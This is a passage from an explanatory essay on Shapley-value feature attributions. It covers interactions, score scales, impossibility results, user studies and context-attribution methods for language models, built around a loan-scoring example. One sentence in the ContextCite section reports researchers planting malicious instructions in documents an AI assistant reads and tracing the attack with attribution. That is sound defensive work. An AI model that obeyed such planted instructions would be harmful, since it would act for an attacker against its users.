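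The result extends to interactions. If a model is a sum of functions of at most n features each, Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor all recover those functions when they include groups of up to n features. The n-Shapley values equal the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 and give the full interaction expansion when n equals the number of features.

With n = 2, n-Shapley values are the same as Faith-Shap values for the loan, but the two methods differ when four features interact. If a 12-point bonus requires four features, n-Shapley gives each pair 4 points and each single feature −3, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 3.6 and each single feature −2.4.

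Bordt and von Luxburg also measure how much a model relies on interactions by averaging the number of features in each term of the expansion, weighted by the term's absolute value. A model without interactions has an average of 1. For the loan, leaving out the base score, the average is (1 × 9 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 12)/27, or about 2.1. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets and found that models without interactions were often nearly as accurate as the others. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high averages but tended to be less accurate.

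Estimating interactions among many features requires precise coalition scores. In a simulation with a known three-way interaction, using too few background samples produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features. These effects disappeared with more samples. A seven-way interaction was detectable, but measuring it precisely would have required an impractical number of samples.

### The scale of the output

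Some interactions depend on the units of the score. Suppose a classifier has log odds of 2z1 + 2z2. The features don't interact on this scale, and each contributes 2. Converting to probabilities gives 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. Each feature alone adds 0.38, but its Shapley value is only 0.24, because Shapley values split the interaction of −0.28 equally between the two features. The interaction appears because the probability has less room to rise once one feature is present.

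*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives formulas for the Shapley values of logit and probit models, which convert a linear score into a probability, and finds that explanations for different outcomes can disagree. A chart of contributions therefore needs to show which scale it uses.

Changing the scale of the score cannot remove every interaction. In the loan table, adding tenure to income leaves the score at 46, while adding it to history raises the score from 43 to 45. Any strictly increasing transformation of the score keeps the first change at zero and the second above zero, so tenure cannot add the same amount in both cases.

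The loan's feature ranking, however, stays the same under every such transformation. It depends only on how the score changes when one feature replaces another, and here replacing tenure with history always raises the score, as does replacing history with income. When replacing one feature with another raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others, a new scale can reverse their ranking.

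### Learning the scale

*Beyond Additivity* proposes sparse isotonic Shapley regression, which learns an increasing transformation T from the table. The method chooses contributions whose sum is as close as possible to T(v), using the Shapley weights. It alternates between fitting T to the current contributions and updating the contributions, keeping only a chosen number of them. The paper's tables describe a model's performance over a whole dataset, so the contributions explain overall performance rather than one prediction.

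In simulations with ten features, the method closely recovered six transformations, including logarithmic and exponential ones. On Boston housing data, the study measured performance first by the negative mean squared error and then by an exponential function of it. In the ordinary Shapley values, this change turned the distance to employment centres from a minor feature into a leading one and made the contributions of several other features negative. The new method's contributions stayed almost the same. In a credit-risk model, the ordinary contribution of residence duration was negative and nearly quadrupled in size after a similar change, while its contribution under the new method stayed near zero.

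The results are stable mostly because the method uses only the order of the scores and because the second performance measure in each pair is an increasing function of the first. The two tables therefore give the same fitting problem, so agreement between the results is not evidence that either set of contributions is right.

A study of prostate cancer data is a more independent test. The ordinary Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third among the predictors of tumour volume, with over 10% of the total, while the new method gave it almost none. Standard variable-selection methods also dropped it, and its p-value in the full regression was 0.6. But this disagreement does not prove the ordinary value wrong, because a p-value measures what a predictor adds when all the others are present, whereas the Shapley value also counts what it adds to smaller models.

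The transformation also changes what the contributions mean, because they add up on the learned scale instead of in points. *Beyond Additivity* normalizes that scale so that the squares of the contributions sum to 1. A lender could not use them to tell an applicant how many of the 27 points came from income.

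## What may a reader conclude from a large, small or negative contribution?

On the original scale, the lender can tell the applicant that income contributed 12 points. This means that replacing whatever the value function uses for a missing income with the applicant's actual income raises the score by 12 points, on average over all the orders in which the features can enter. The applicant may want to know something else about income.

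| Question about income | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much does it add on average over all orders? | 12 points | the Shapley value |
| How much would the score drop if only income were missing? | 22 points | 67 − 45 |
| How much does it add to an empty application? | 6 points | 46 − 40 |
| What would the score be if income were 5% higher? | unknown | another run of the model |
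| Does income predict repayment among borrowers in general? | unknown | a statistical test on data about borrowers |
| Would a pay rise make this applicant likelier to repay? | unknown | causal evidence about borrowers |

Kumar and colleagues treat the whole explanation as an answer to "Why 67 rather than 40?" They object that this comparison may mean little to the person who asked. The 40 is usually an average over many applicants, and there may be no real application with that score.

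A contribution does not measure statistical significance. Suppose the model overfitted its training data and learned a coincidental link between job tenure and repayment. Tenure would still contribute 5 points to this applicant's score, because the model uses it. Software can attach a standard error to the 5, but that reflects only the error from sampling coalitions, and it shrinks towards zero as more are sampled, whether or not the link is real.

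A feature's contribution also shouldn't be read as its causal effect. Entering a higher income on the form changes one input, while earning a higher income can change several. For instance, an applicant who moves to a better-paid job starts again at zero on job tenure. The model may also misrepresent whether extra income makes borrowers more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing contributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

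### The sign of a contribution and the direction of change

A feature's contribution can be positive even when increasing the feature would lower the score, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose a model has one feature and f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the background data. The average score is ⅓, so the contribution of x is x² − ⅓. The effect of a small increase in x depends instead on the slope, 2x. At x = −0.9, the contribution is about 0.48, but the slope is −1.8, so a small increase in x lowers the score.

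| Input x | Score | Contribution | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | −1.8 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | −0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.24 | +0.6 |
| 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 | +1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.48 | +1.8 |

At x = −0.9, the contribution is positive because the score is well above average, but raising x to −0.8 lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.64. At x = 0.58, the contribution is almost zero, although the score is rising steeply. The contribution and the slope have opposite signs for exactly half of the inputs.

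Kumar and colleagues give an example in which no change to the feature can raise the score. The model is f = 2 − (x − 1)², and x is standard normal, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a contribution of 2 and a score of 2, the highest the model can give. This person might try to raise x further, since 1 is above average and the contribution is positive, but that would lower the score.

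Linear models have a milder form of the same problem. A feature's contribution is w(x − average), where w is its weight and x its value. If extra income raises the score, an applicant with a below-average income still gets a negative contribution from it. Dividing the contribution by the feature's distance from the average recovers w. For a nonlinear model, the same division gives only the average rate of change between the reference and the input, which may differ from the rate at the input.

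### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about inferences from feature contributions. One motivating example is a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that a criterion "had no effect" on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here uses the average score over the background data as the base score. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same contribution as it would if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP under the marginal rule meet both conditions. SHAP under the conditional rule can violate linearity, as it did for the model f = x1 when it gave the unused feature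 x2 a contribution of 0.8.

The user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves a little from its current value, for example whether the score rises or falls. The user sees only the contributions and answers by applying some rule to them, which may involve chance. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its lowest rate of correct answers on any model whose score rises, and its lowest rate on any model whose score falls. Tossing a coin gives rates of 50% and 50%, and always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%. They prove that no rule can make the two rates add up to more than 100%.

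This requires two assumptions. The background data must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is interested in. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough.

The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but have the same explanation. Suppose x is again spread evenly between −1 and 1, the input is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Within the neighbourhood, model A is x, which rises as x increases, and model B is −x, which falls. Outside it, both models also subtract 3.125 times the distance from x to the neighbourhood's nearest edge. This penalty averages 1 over the background, so both models have an average score of −1. Both score 0 at the input, so both give x a contribution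 of 0 − (−1) = +1.

Changing the penalty can give both models any other contribution. If there are more features, neither model has to use them, and their contributions are then all zero. Because the two explanations are identical, any rule based on them must return "rising" equally often for both models. A rule that returns "rising" 70% of the time is right at most 70% of the time for model A and at most 30% for model B.

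The trick works because completeness ties the contribution to the average score, which depends on inputs far from the one under study. The gradient is the list of slopes at the input, so it doesn't depend on those distant inputs. It is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer for small enough changes.

The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

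A worst-case result doesn't show how often the sign misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate this for a simple family of models, f = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They find that the contribution and the slope have opposite signs with a probability between 25% and 50%. Their proposition requires the average of xⁿ in the background data to be between ½ and 1. It also seems to require the average of x to be zero, which the printed statement omits. With n = 2, the probability is 31% if the background values are 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, but only about 2% if they are all 0.8.

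### Trained networks

To see whether trained models are easier to interpret, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three standard image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points and explained each network's output on 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies.

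The first task, recourse, was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gives a higher average score. The rule was to answer "raise" if the contribution exceeded a threshold. The second task, sensitivity, was to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, which matters for finding spurious features such as a watermark on an X-ray. The rule for this task used the contribution's absolute size.

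SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they also failed in many cases. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. The LIME in these tests added normal noise to the inputs and returned slopes, so its success doesn't apply to the version that keeps or removes features.

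Part of SHAP's poor result on recourse comes from the rule used to read it. Even for a linear model, the sign of w(x − average) matches the sign of w only when x is above average, which is about half the time. A fairer rule would consider whether the feature is above or below its average. The same sign mismatch may explain why Integrated Gradients usually did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. Every input lies at or above the minimum, so the sign is then always right in a linear model. The theorem is unaffected, because it holds for a fixed input and any rule. The experiment is still a fair warning for the many people who read SHAP charts without checking where the feature lies relative to its average.

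*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across a group of trained models that perform about equally well. In most cases, SHAP and LIME identified the features to which the models were most sensitive, but neither fully captured the direction of change. This suggests that a large contribution is a better guide to which features affect the output than to how the output would change if those features changed.

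### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, revised November) whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's other predictions. If the applicant knows that the lender uses a decision tree, the score of 67 rules out every tree that gives this application a different score, and the contributions of 12, 10 and 5 rule out more trees. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough group of other applicants drawn at random, there is some chance that the contributions rule out a combination of scores that the 67 alone allowed. If every such combination remains possible, the explanation is uninformative.

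SHAP under the marginal rule is provably uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. The proof assumes continuous features, so another applicant will almost certainly differ from ours in income, history and tenure. The marginal rule computes our applicant's contributions from the model's scores on inputs that keep at least one of our applicant's values, and from the overall average score. A deep enough tree can enclose the other applicant in a tiny leaf that none of those inputs reach. That leaf can have any score, because changes elsewhere in the tree can offset its effect on the average. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of leaves, and once the sampled applicants have used them all, the contributions can no longer be adjusted.

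Explaining more applicants doesn't help if tree depth is unlimited, because the negative result holds for any finite number of explanations. It also holds for sums of one-feature functions if each function can be a tree of unlimited depth. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that SHAP recovers such functions exactly, minus their averages, but each explanation recovers a function's value at only one point, and a sufficiently deep tree can take any value at the next point.

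Being "informative" is a weak requirement here. The explanation only has to exclude something, and any maximum depth will do, even 1,000 levels. Günther and colleagues call this a necessary condition for a useful explanation, but explicitly not a sufficient one. The applicant also has to know the limit on depth, so the lender would need to report it with the contributions.

### How far do the theorems reach?

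Both theorems allow models that a lender would be unlikely to train. A tree with a tiny leaf around one sampled applicant was built for a proof, and training software usually limits depth or requires several cases per leaf. If one could show that trained models change slowly between similar inputs, contributions might be more informative about those inputs. Günther and colleagues' positive results suggest this. For example, gradients become informative when the model's slope can't change too fast. But a SHAP chart doesn't show whether a model has such a limit.

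A second reply is that contributions were never meant to predict small changes. The 12, 10 and 5 account for the 27 points between the reference and the applicant, and neither theorem gives a reason to doubt that. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't help someone who wanted advice on how to get a higher score.

Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data, where an explanation can suggest something to check and a wrong suggestion does little harm. They worry about high-risk uses, where the recipient expects to rely on the conclusion.

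Querying the model directly shows how its output responds to a changed input. If the applicant asks about a 5% higher income, the lender can enter it and see the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that random queries can also give guarantees if the output can't change faster than a known rate, because any sizeable change must then extend over a range of inputs that enough queries will hit. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 model runs would detect a 1% change in output over 90% of the time, without false alarms.

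### Credit for irrelevant features

Another criticism is that a feature can receive credit even if it isn't needed for the output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their current values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

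Their example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and fixing fewer of them does not, even if feature 1 is also fixed at 0. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant. Yet if absent features are 0 and 1 equally often, the Shapley value of feature 1 is 0.172, while the other three get −0.120 each.

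The numbers are correct as average changes. The model returns 1 for 3 of the 16 possible inputs, an average of 0.19. All three have feature 1 at zero, so learning that feature 1 is zero doubles the average to 0.38. The other features then lower it to 0. A reader who takes the feature with the largest number to be the main reason for the output of 0 will pick the only feature that raised the average.

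Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features on all 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for about 75% of these function-input pairs, outranked a relevant feature for about 10%, and had the largest value of all for only 0.16%. These percentages count every function equally, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in trained models.

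Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every number of features from four up, an irrelevant feature can have the largest value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds similar failures in models whose output can't change abruptly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature that is irrelevant under the definition above remains irrelevant if only the smallest sufficient sets count. This is a reply to the possible objection that the results depend on how relevance is defined.

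The critics now attribute the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley value. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping Shapley values but changing the table of scores they are computed from. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, also identifies other measures derived from the Shapley value as candidates for avoiding the problem. One possible new table of scores gives a coalition 1 if it guarantees the model's output and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then becomes a null player and gets 0, while the other three features get ⅓ each. But such a table records only whether the output is certain, so it couldn't show the loan applicant where 27 points came from.

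Kumar and colleagues draw on research into how people explain things to one another to make a related point. In one example, a beetle's wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People prefer to cite the temperature, because the long wings require it and neither mutation is necessary by itself. The Shapley value gives the temperature ⅔ but still gives each mutation ⅙, so a positive contribution doesn't show that the outcome needed the feature.

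### Do contributions help people decide?

In Lundberg and Lee's 2017 user studies, people divided credit much as the Shapley value does. But they already knew the score, and nobody asked them to predict how a change would affect it. In one story, a patient has two symptoms and a sickness score of 2. Each symptom contributes 1 to that score, yet curing either one would raise it to 5.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether each case they reviewed was a risk. They completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on financial, health and income risks. Some reviews came without an explanation. The others showed contributions from one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features.

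The table compares the odds of a correct decision and of higher confidence with those for reviews without an explanation, so 1 means no difference. The odds of calling an explanation clear are relative to the average explanation. To save time, a trained network produced the contributions, and the last column shows how often the network's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run.

| Absent features take | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear | Top feature matched |
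| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the value zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| their average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| evenly spread random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| values from data rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| values that fit the kept features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
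| values from altered inputs with a target output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| values from data rows with certain outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy, though the standard errors in that column run from 0.14 to 0.23, so moderate gains or losses remain possible. Some versions clearly raised participants' confidence, but the ordinary marginal rule made little difference. The network was worst at reproducing the two versions that raised confidence most, so participants became surer of their decisions after seeing explanations that often ranked the wrong feature first. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output. They also found that common automatic tests of explanations, such as whether the credit falls on only a few features, did not predict which explanations people found clear or trusted.

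Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that fit this one. In an interview study and survey, many data scientists misunderstood the SHAP software's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. At one company, managers declared a model useful because some of its most important features matched their intuitions about the business.

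Explanations can help when they give people information that the prediction doesn't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with the help of an AI. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions when people had to spot deceptive texts. They helped little when people judged sentiment, which the reanalysis attributes to the explanations adding little to what participants could already work out. These experiments concern explanations in general and aren't a test of Shapley values. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey in which user studies gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

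### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Methods can assign different contributions to the same feature and all be correct. In the loan example, job tenure gets 14 points when it is removed from the full application, 0 when it is added to the empty one, and 5 as its Shapley value. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such disagreements to how a method replaces absent features and how it treats interactions. An analyst who faces conflicting charts can therefore start by checking whether the methods use the same value function.

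Models that make the same prediction for a case can also give different contributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the SHAP values of such models, using 93,510 pairs from 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the three most important features were not the same, and in 8.0% the two lists had no feature in common. The first figure may overstate the difference, because a near tie for third place is enough to make two lists differ. Sampling noise was not the cause, since repeated TreeSHAP runs on one model gave identical values. If a lender replaces its model with another that also approves the applicant, the stated reasons may well change, so a reader cannot assume they are facts about the applicant.

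A reader can take some reassurance when different methods give similar contributions. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and finds similar patterns for loan length and size. It treats this as evidence that the patterns don't come from the quirks of one technique, but warns that they may still be neither correct nor causal. The evidence is weaker than three independent results would be, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both methods for calculating Shapley values and tend to agree whenever they fill in absent features the same way. LIME is a more independent check, but it too can run the model on combinations of values that no borrower has.

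## How well do additive explanations work for language models?

Unlike a loan model, which takes a fixed set of columns and returns one number, a language model takes text of any length and returns more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Building an additive explanation for a language model therefore requires first deciding which pieces of the text count as features and how to turn the output into a number.

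### Turning text into a table of scores

A common solution is to keep the model's response fixed and compute how probable it would have been after a different prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such a score to trace a response back to the documents in the prompt. Its features are usually sentences, and the user's question always stays in place. The model first responds to the complete prompt. For each coalition of sentences, the method then runs the model on the shortened prompt and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the successive tokens of the original response.

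The same method can explain a single statement within a response, with the question and the earlier part of the response kept fixed. Keeping the earlier text fixed can hide the role of the documents. If the first sentence of a response gives the applicant's income and the third repeats it, the model can copy the figure from the first, so the payslip may get little credit for the third sentence.

A high contribution means that a sentence made the response more probable, whether or not the sentence supports what the response says. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence may well have the largest contribution. This is useful for finding the error, but the sentence is a poor citation for the false statement.

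How well an additive explanation works also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a lender's assistant has a payslip and a bank statement that both show the applicant's income. The model gives the correct income a probability of 0.01 with neither document, 0.95 with either one alone and 0.99 with both.

| Score | Gap | Shapley value of each document | Drop after removing one document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
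| Probability p | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Log-probability, ln p | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 9.19 | 4.60 | 1.65 |

The two documents get equal contributions on every scale because they are interchangeable. But removing one lowers the log-probability by 1% of its gap and the log odds by 18% of theirs, so the second document looks almost useless on one scale and moderately useful on the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log odds because a linear surrogate can produce any number, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long response tends to have larger contributions than a short one.

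Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so the score has to come from a new response to each shortened prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the new response with a sentence from the original one using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. This handles rephrasing better than probabilities do. If removing a sentence from the prompt leads the model to phrase the same fact differently, the probability of the original wording falls even though the content has not changed.

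A third kind of score is whether the answer is right. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, treated 100 adjectives in an instruction as the features and scored each multiple-choice answer 1 or 0. The contributions depended heavily on whether the instruction came before or after the question. For GPT-4o mini, the average contribution of "quick" was −0.003 before and +0.013 after, and that of "academic" was −0.006 before and +0.009 after. These changes are about one or two percentage points of accuracy, and the main experiment sampled only 200 coalitions of the 100 adjectives per question, so some of the sign changes may be noise. The rankings of adjectives were also nearly unrelated across models from different developers.

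### Deleting text and masking it

The simplest way to remove a sentence is to delete it. This works with any model, but it moves all the later text forward and can leave a "he" or "this" without anything to refer to. Deleting single words is more disruptive because it leaves much of the remaining text ungrammatical, so Rezaee and colleagues use whole sentences.

Masking leaves a sentence in the text but stops the model from using it. This is done through attention, the mechanism by which a language model takes information from earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Attention to the sentence is set to zero in every layer, while the other tokens keep their positions. The remaining input therefore has gaps in its position numbering, unlike ordinary text. Masking also requires access to the model's internals. Another option is to replace the sentence with a placeholder.

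These options are different value functions, so exact explanations based on them can still disagree.

### Sparse surrogates

ContextCite draws random coalitions in which each sentence has an even chance of staying, and records the log odds of the original response for each one. It then fits an additive surrogate with a lasso, which sets many contributions to zero. In one example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 coalitions. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 contributions from 32 scores, but the lasso can find a good fit if only a few sentences matter. Two sentences mattered here, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

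Because every coalition is equally likely, the contributions approximate Banzhaf values, apart from the shrinkage that the lasso causes, so they don't have to sum to the gap. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which presents techniques for computing leave-one-out scores faster, describes ContextCite as an approximation of those scores. A leave-one-out score is the drop after removing one sentence from the complete prompt, and it can differ greatly from the Banzhaf value. In the income example, each document has a leave-one-out score of 1.65 in log odds but a Banzhaf value of 4.60.

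Rezaee and colleagues similarly adapted LIME as a baseline for their own method, ESCI. Their version of LIME removes whole sentences and fits a lasso to at most 1,000 shortened prompts, or about 3% of the 32,768 coalitions for a prompt of 15 sentences. ESCI trains a separate network on 20,000 responses from the model, then explains new prompts without running the model again, so it needs fewer runs overall than LIME when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

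Both methods were tested on short biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. For a chosen sentence of the biography, each method selected facts from the prompt. Llama then wrote one new biography from only the selected facts and another from the remaining facts. A second model scored each new biography from 0 to 1 on whether it implied the chosen sentence.

| Selection method | Selected facts only | Selected facts removed | Difference |
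| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME with BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| ESCI | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.65 | −0.24 |

The differences look small partly because the scoring compares implication only with contradiction. It ignores the neutral option, so a text unrelated to the sentence can score near 0.5. The 0.53 in the first row may therefore mean that the remaining facts gave little evidence for or against the chosen sentence.

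Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost of ContextCite by learning one surrogate for all prompts. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights for the earlier tokens. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient, and the contribution of a sentence is

φ_i = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from head h to sentence i),

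where θ_h is the coefficient of head h. AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 training prompts with 32 random coalitions each, or 64,000 model runs. After that, an explanation takes less than half the time of one run. Its accuracy was similar to that of surrogates that used many coalitions for each prompt. A plain average over all heads did much worse, especially for the model Phi-3.5-mini, probably because many heads attend to text that has no bearing on the response.

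AT2 can also treat the sentences of a model's intermediate reasoning as features and estimate which of them led to the final answer. But it never removes anything from the prompt it explains, so the contributions it estimates for an unusual prompt could be misleading without any sign of a problem.

### How well do the surrogates predict new ablations?

The standard test removes new random sets of sentences, predicts the effect by adding up the contributions of the remaining sentences, and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ran this test on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Besides ContextCite and AttriBoT, they tested TracLLM, which searches long prompts using scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style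 values with a search for similar internal states of the model. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Method | TyDi QA (questions on a Wikipedia article) | HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContextCite | 0.90–0.97 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.85–0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88–0.94 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.84–0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.64–0.76 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.71–0.82 |
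| TokenShapley | 0.39–0.56 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.26–0.33 |

ContextCite does well, which is expected because it fits its surrogate to random ablations. Its results are lowest on HotpotQA, perhaps because an answer that needs two documents together involves an interaction between them. On all three datasets, it does worst with the largest model.

Rank correlation ignores the size of a surrogate's errors, so it can be high even when the surrogate fits the scores poorly. In the loan example, the Shapley surrogate accounts for only 26% of the variation in the scores, but its rank correlation with them is 0.95, the same as for the equally weighted surrogate, which fits much better. The random ablations also remove about half the sentences on average, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of removing one sentence from a complete prompt.

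For some purposes, the order of the contributions is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents, as an attacker might on a web page that an AI assistant reads. When the attack worked, ContextCite gave the planted text the largest contribution more than 95% of the time. They also improved a model's answers on two question-answering datasets by rerunning it with only the sentences that had the highest contributions.

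### Leave-one-out scores for long prompts

Leave-one-out scores are easier to explain to a user than Banzhaf or Shapley values, but computing them directly takes one model run per feature. AttriBoT reduces this computation, partly by replacing the original model with a smaller one, though the scores become less faithful as the replacement gets smaller.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, using a number of runs proportional to

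√log(1/ε) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant factor, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million.

The algorithm lets each token be partly masked, with a setting between 0 (fully active) and 1 (fully masked), and the score is a smooth function of all the settings. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training a network, gives the slope of the score with respect to every setting in a single pass. The slopes describe only small changes, so the algorithm also estimates the curvature and higher-order terms by tracking how the slopes change along random directions. It then masks the tokens whose estimates look least reliable (about 1/ε tokens) one at a time to get their exact scores.

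The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly and by an amount that does not depend on the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor.

Each run of the model takes more computation than an ordinary one because it tracks several orders of derivatives, and the method needs access to the model's internals. The error, ε, is the same for every token, and in a long prompt most single tokens probably change the score by less than that, so the algorithm can find the few tokens that matter but can't rank the rest.

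### Random outputs

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. This randomness affects scores that compare newly generated responses, but not scores based on the probability of a fixed response.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines whether the Shapley axioms hold for language models. Completeness depends on the intermediate scores cancelling, and they may not cancel if the software reruns the model each time it needs a score. Suppose a language model produced the loan scores, and it gave the coalition of income and history 53 when the software computed the contributions of income and history, but 56 when the software computed the contribution of tenure. The contributions would be 12, 10 and 4, which sum to 26 instead of 27.

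Storing the first score for each coalition and reusing it restores completeness and reduces the number of runs from about M·2^M to 2^M. Naudot and colleagues compared this with two methods that need fewer runs. One is leave-one-out. The other slides a small window along the prompt and computes Shapley values for the features inside it, while keeping all the features outside it.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
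| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value, new run each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, stored scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" entries for new runs are weaker guarantees than they seem. The null player axiom applies only if adding a feature left the observed score unchanged in every comparison. With random responses, even a feature the model ignores will rarely meet this condition, so it will usually get a small nonzero contribution.

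Naudot and colleagues' sliding-window example contains a mistake. In the example, the four features a, b, c and d together have a value of 2, a and b alone have a value of 1, as do b and c alone, and every other coalition has a value of 0. Naudot and colleagues report contributions of ½, ½, ¼ and 0, but these leave out the features beyond the window, which their algorithm keeps. Including those features gives 1, 1, ¾ and ½. Their conclusion still holds, because the corrected contributions sum to 3¼ instead of 2, and a and c get different amounts although they are interchangeable.

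Storing the scores ensures that the contributions have the right sum, but the individual contributions can still be wrong. For example, if the stored score for income and history were 56 while its long-run average was 53, the contributions would be 12.5, 10.5 and 4. These correctly sum to 27, but the correct values are 12, 10 and 5. Averaging several responses per coalition reduces this error, and storing the average also preserves completeness. However, this takes several times as many runs, which is a serious drawback for models that reason at length before they answer.

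### When the model can answer without the context

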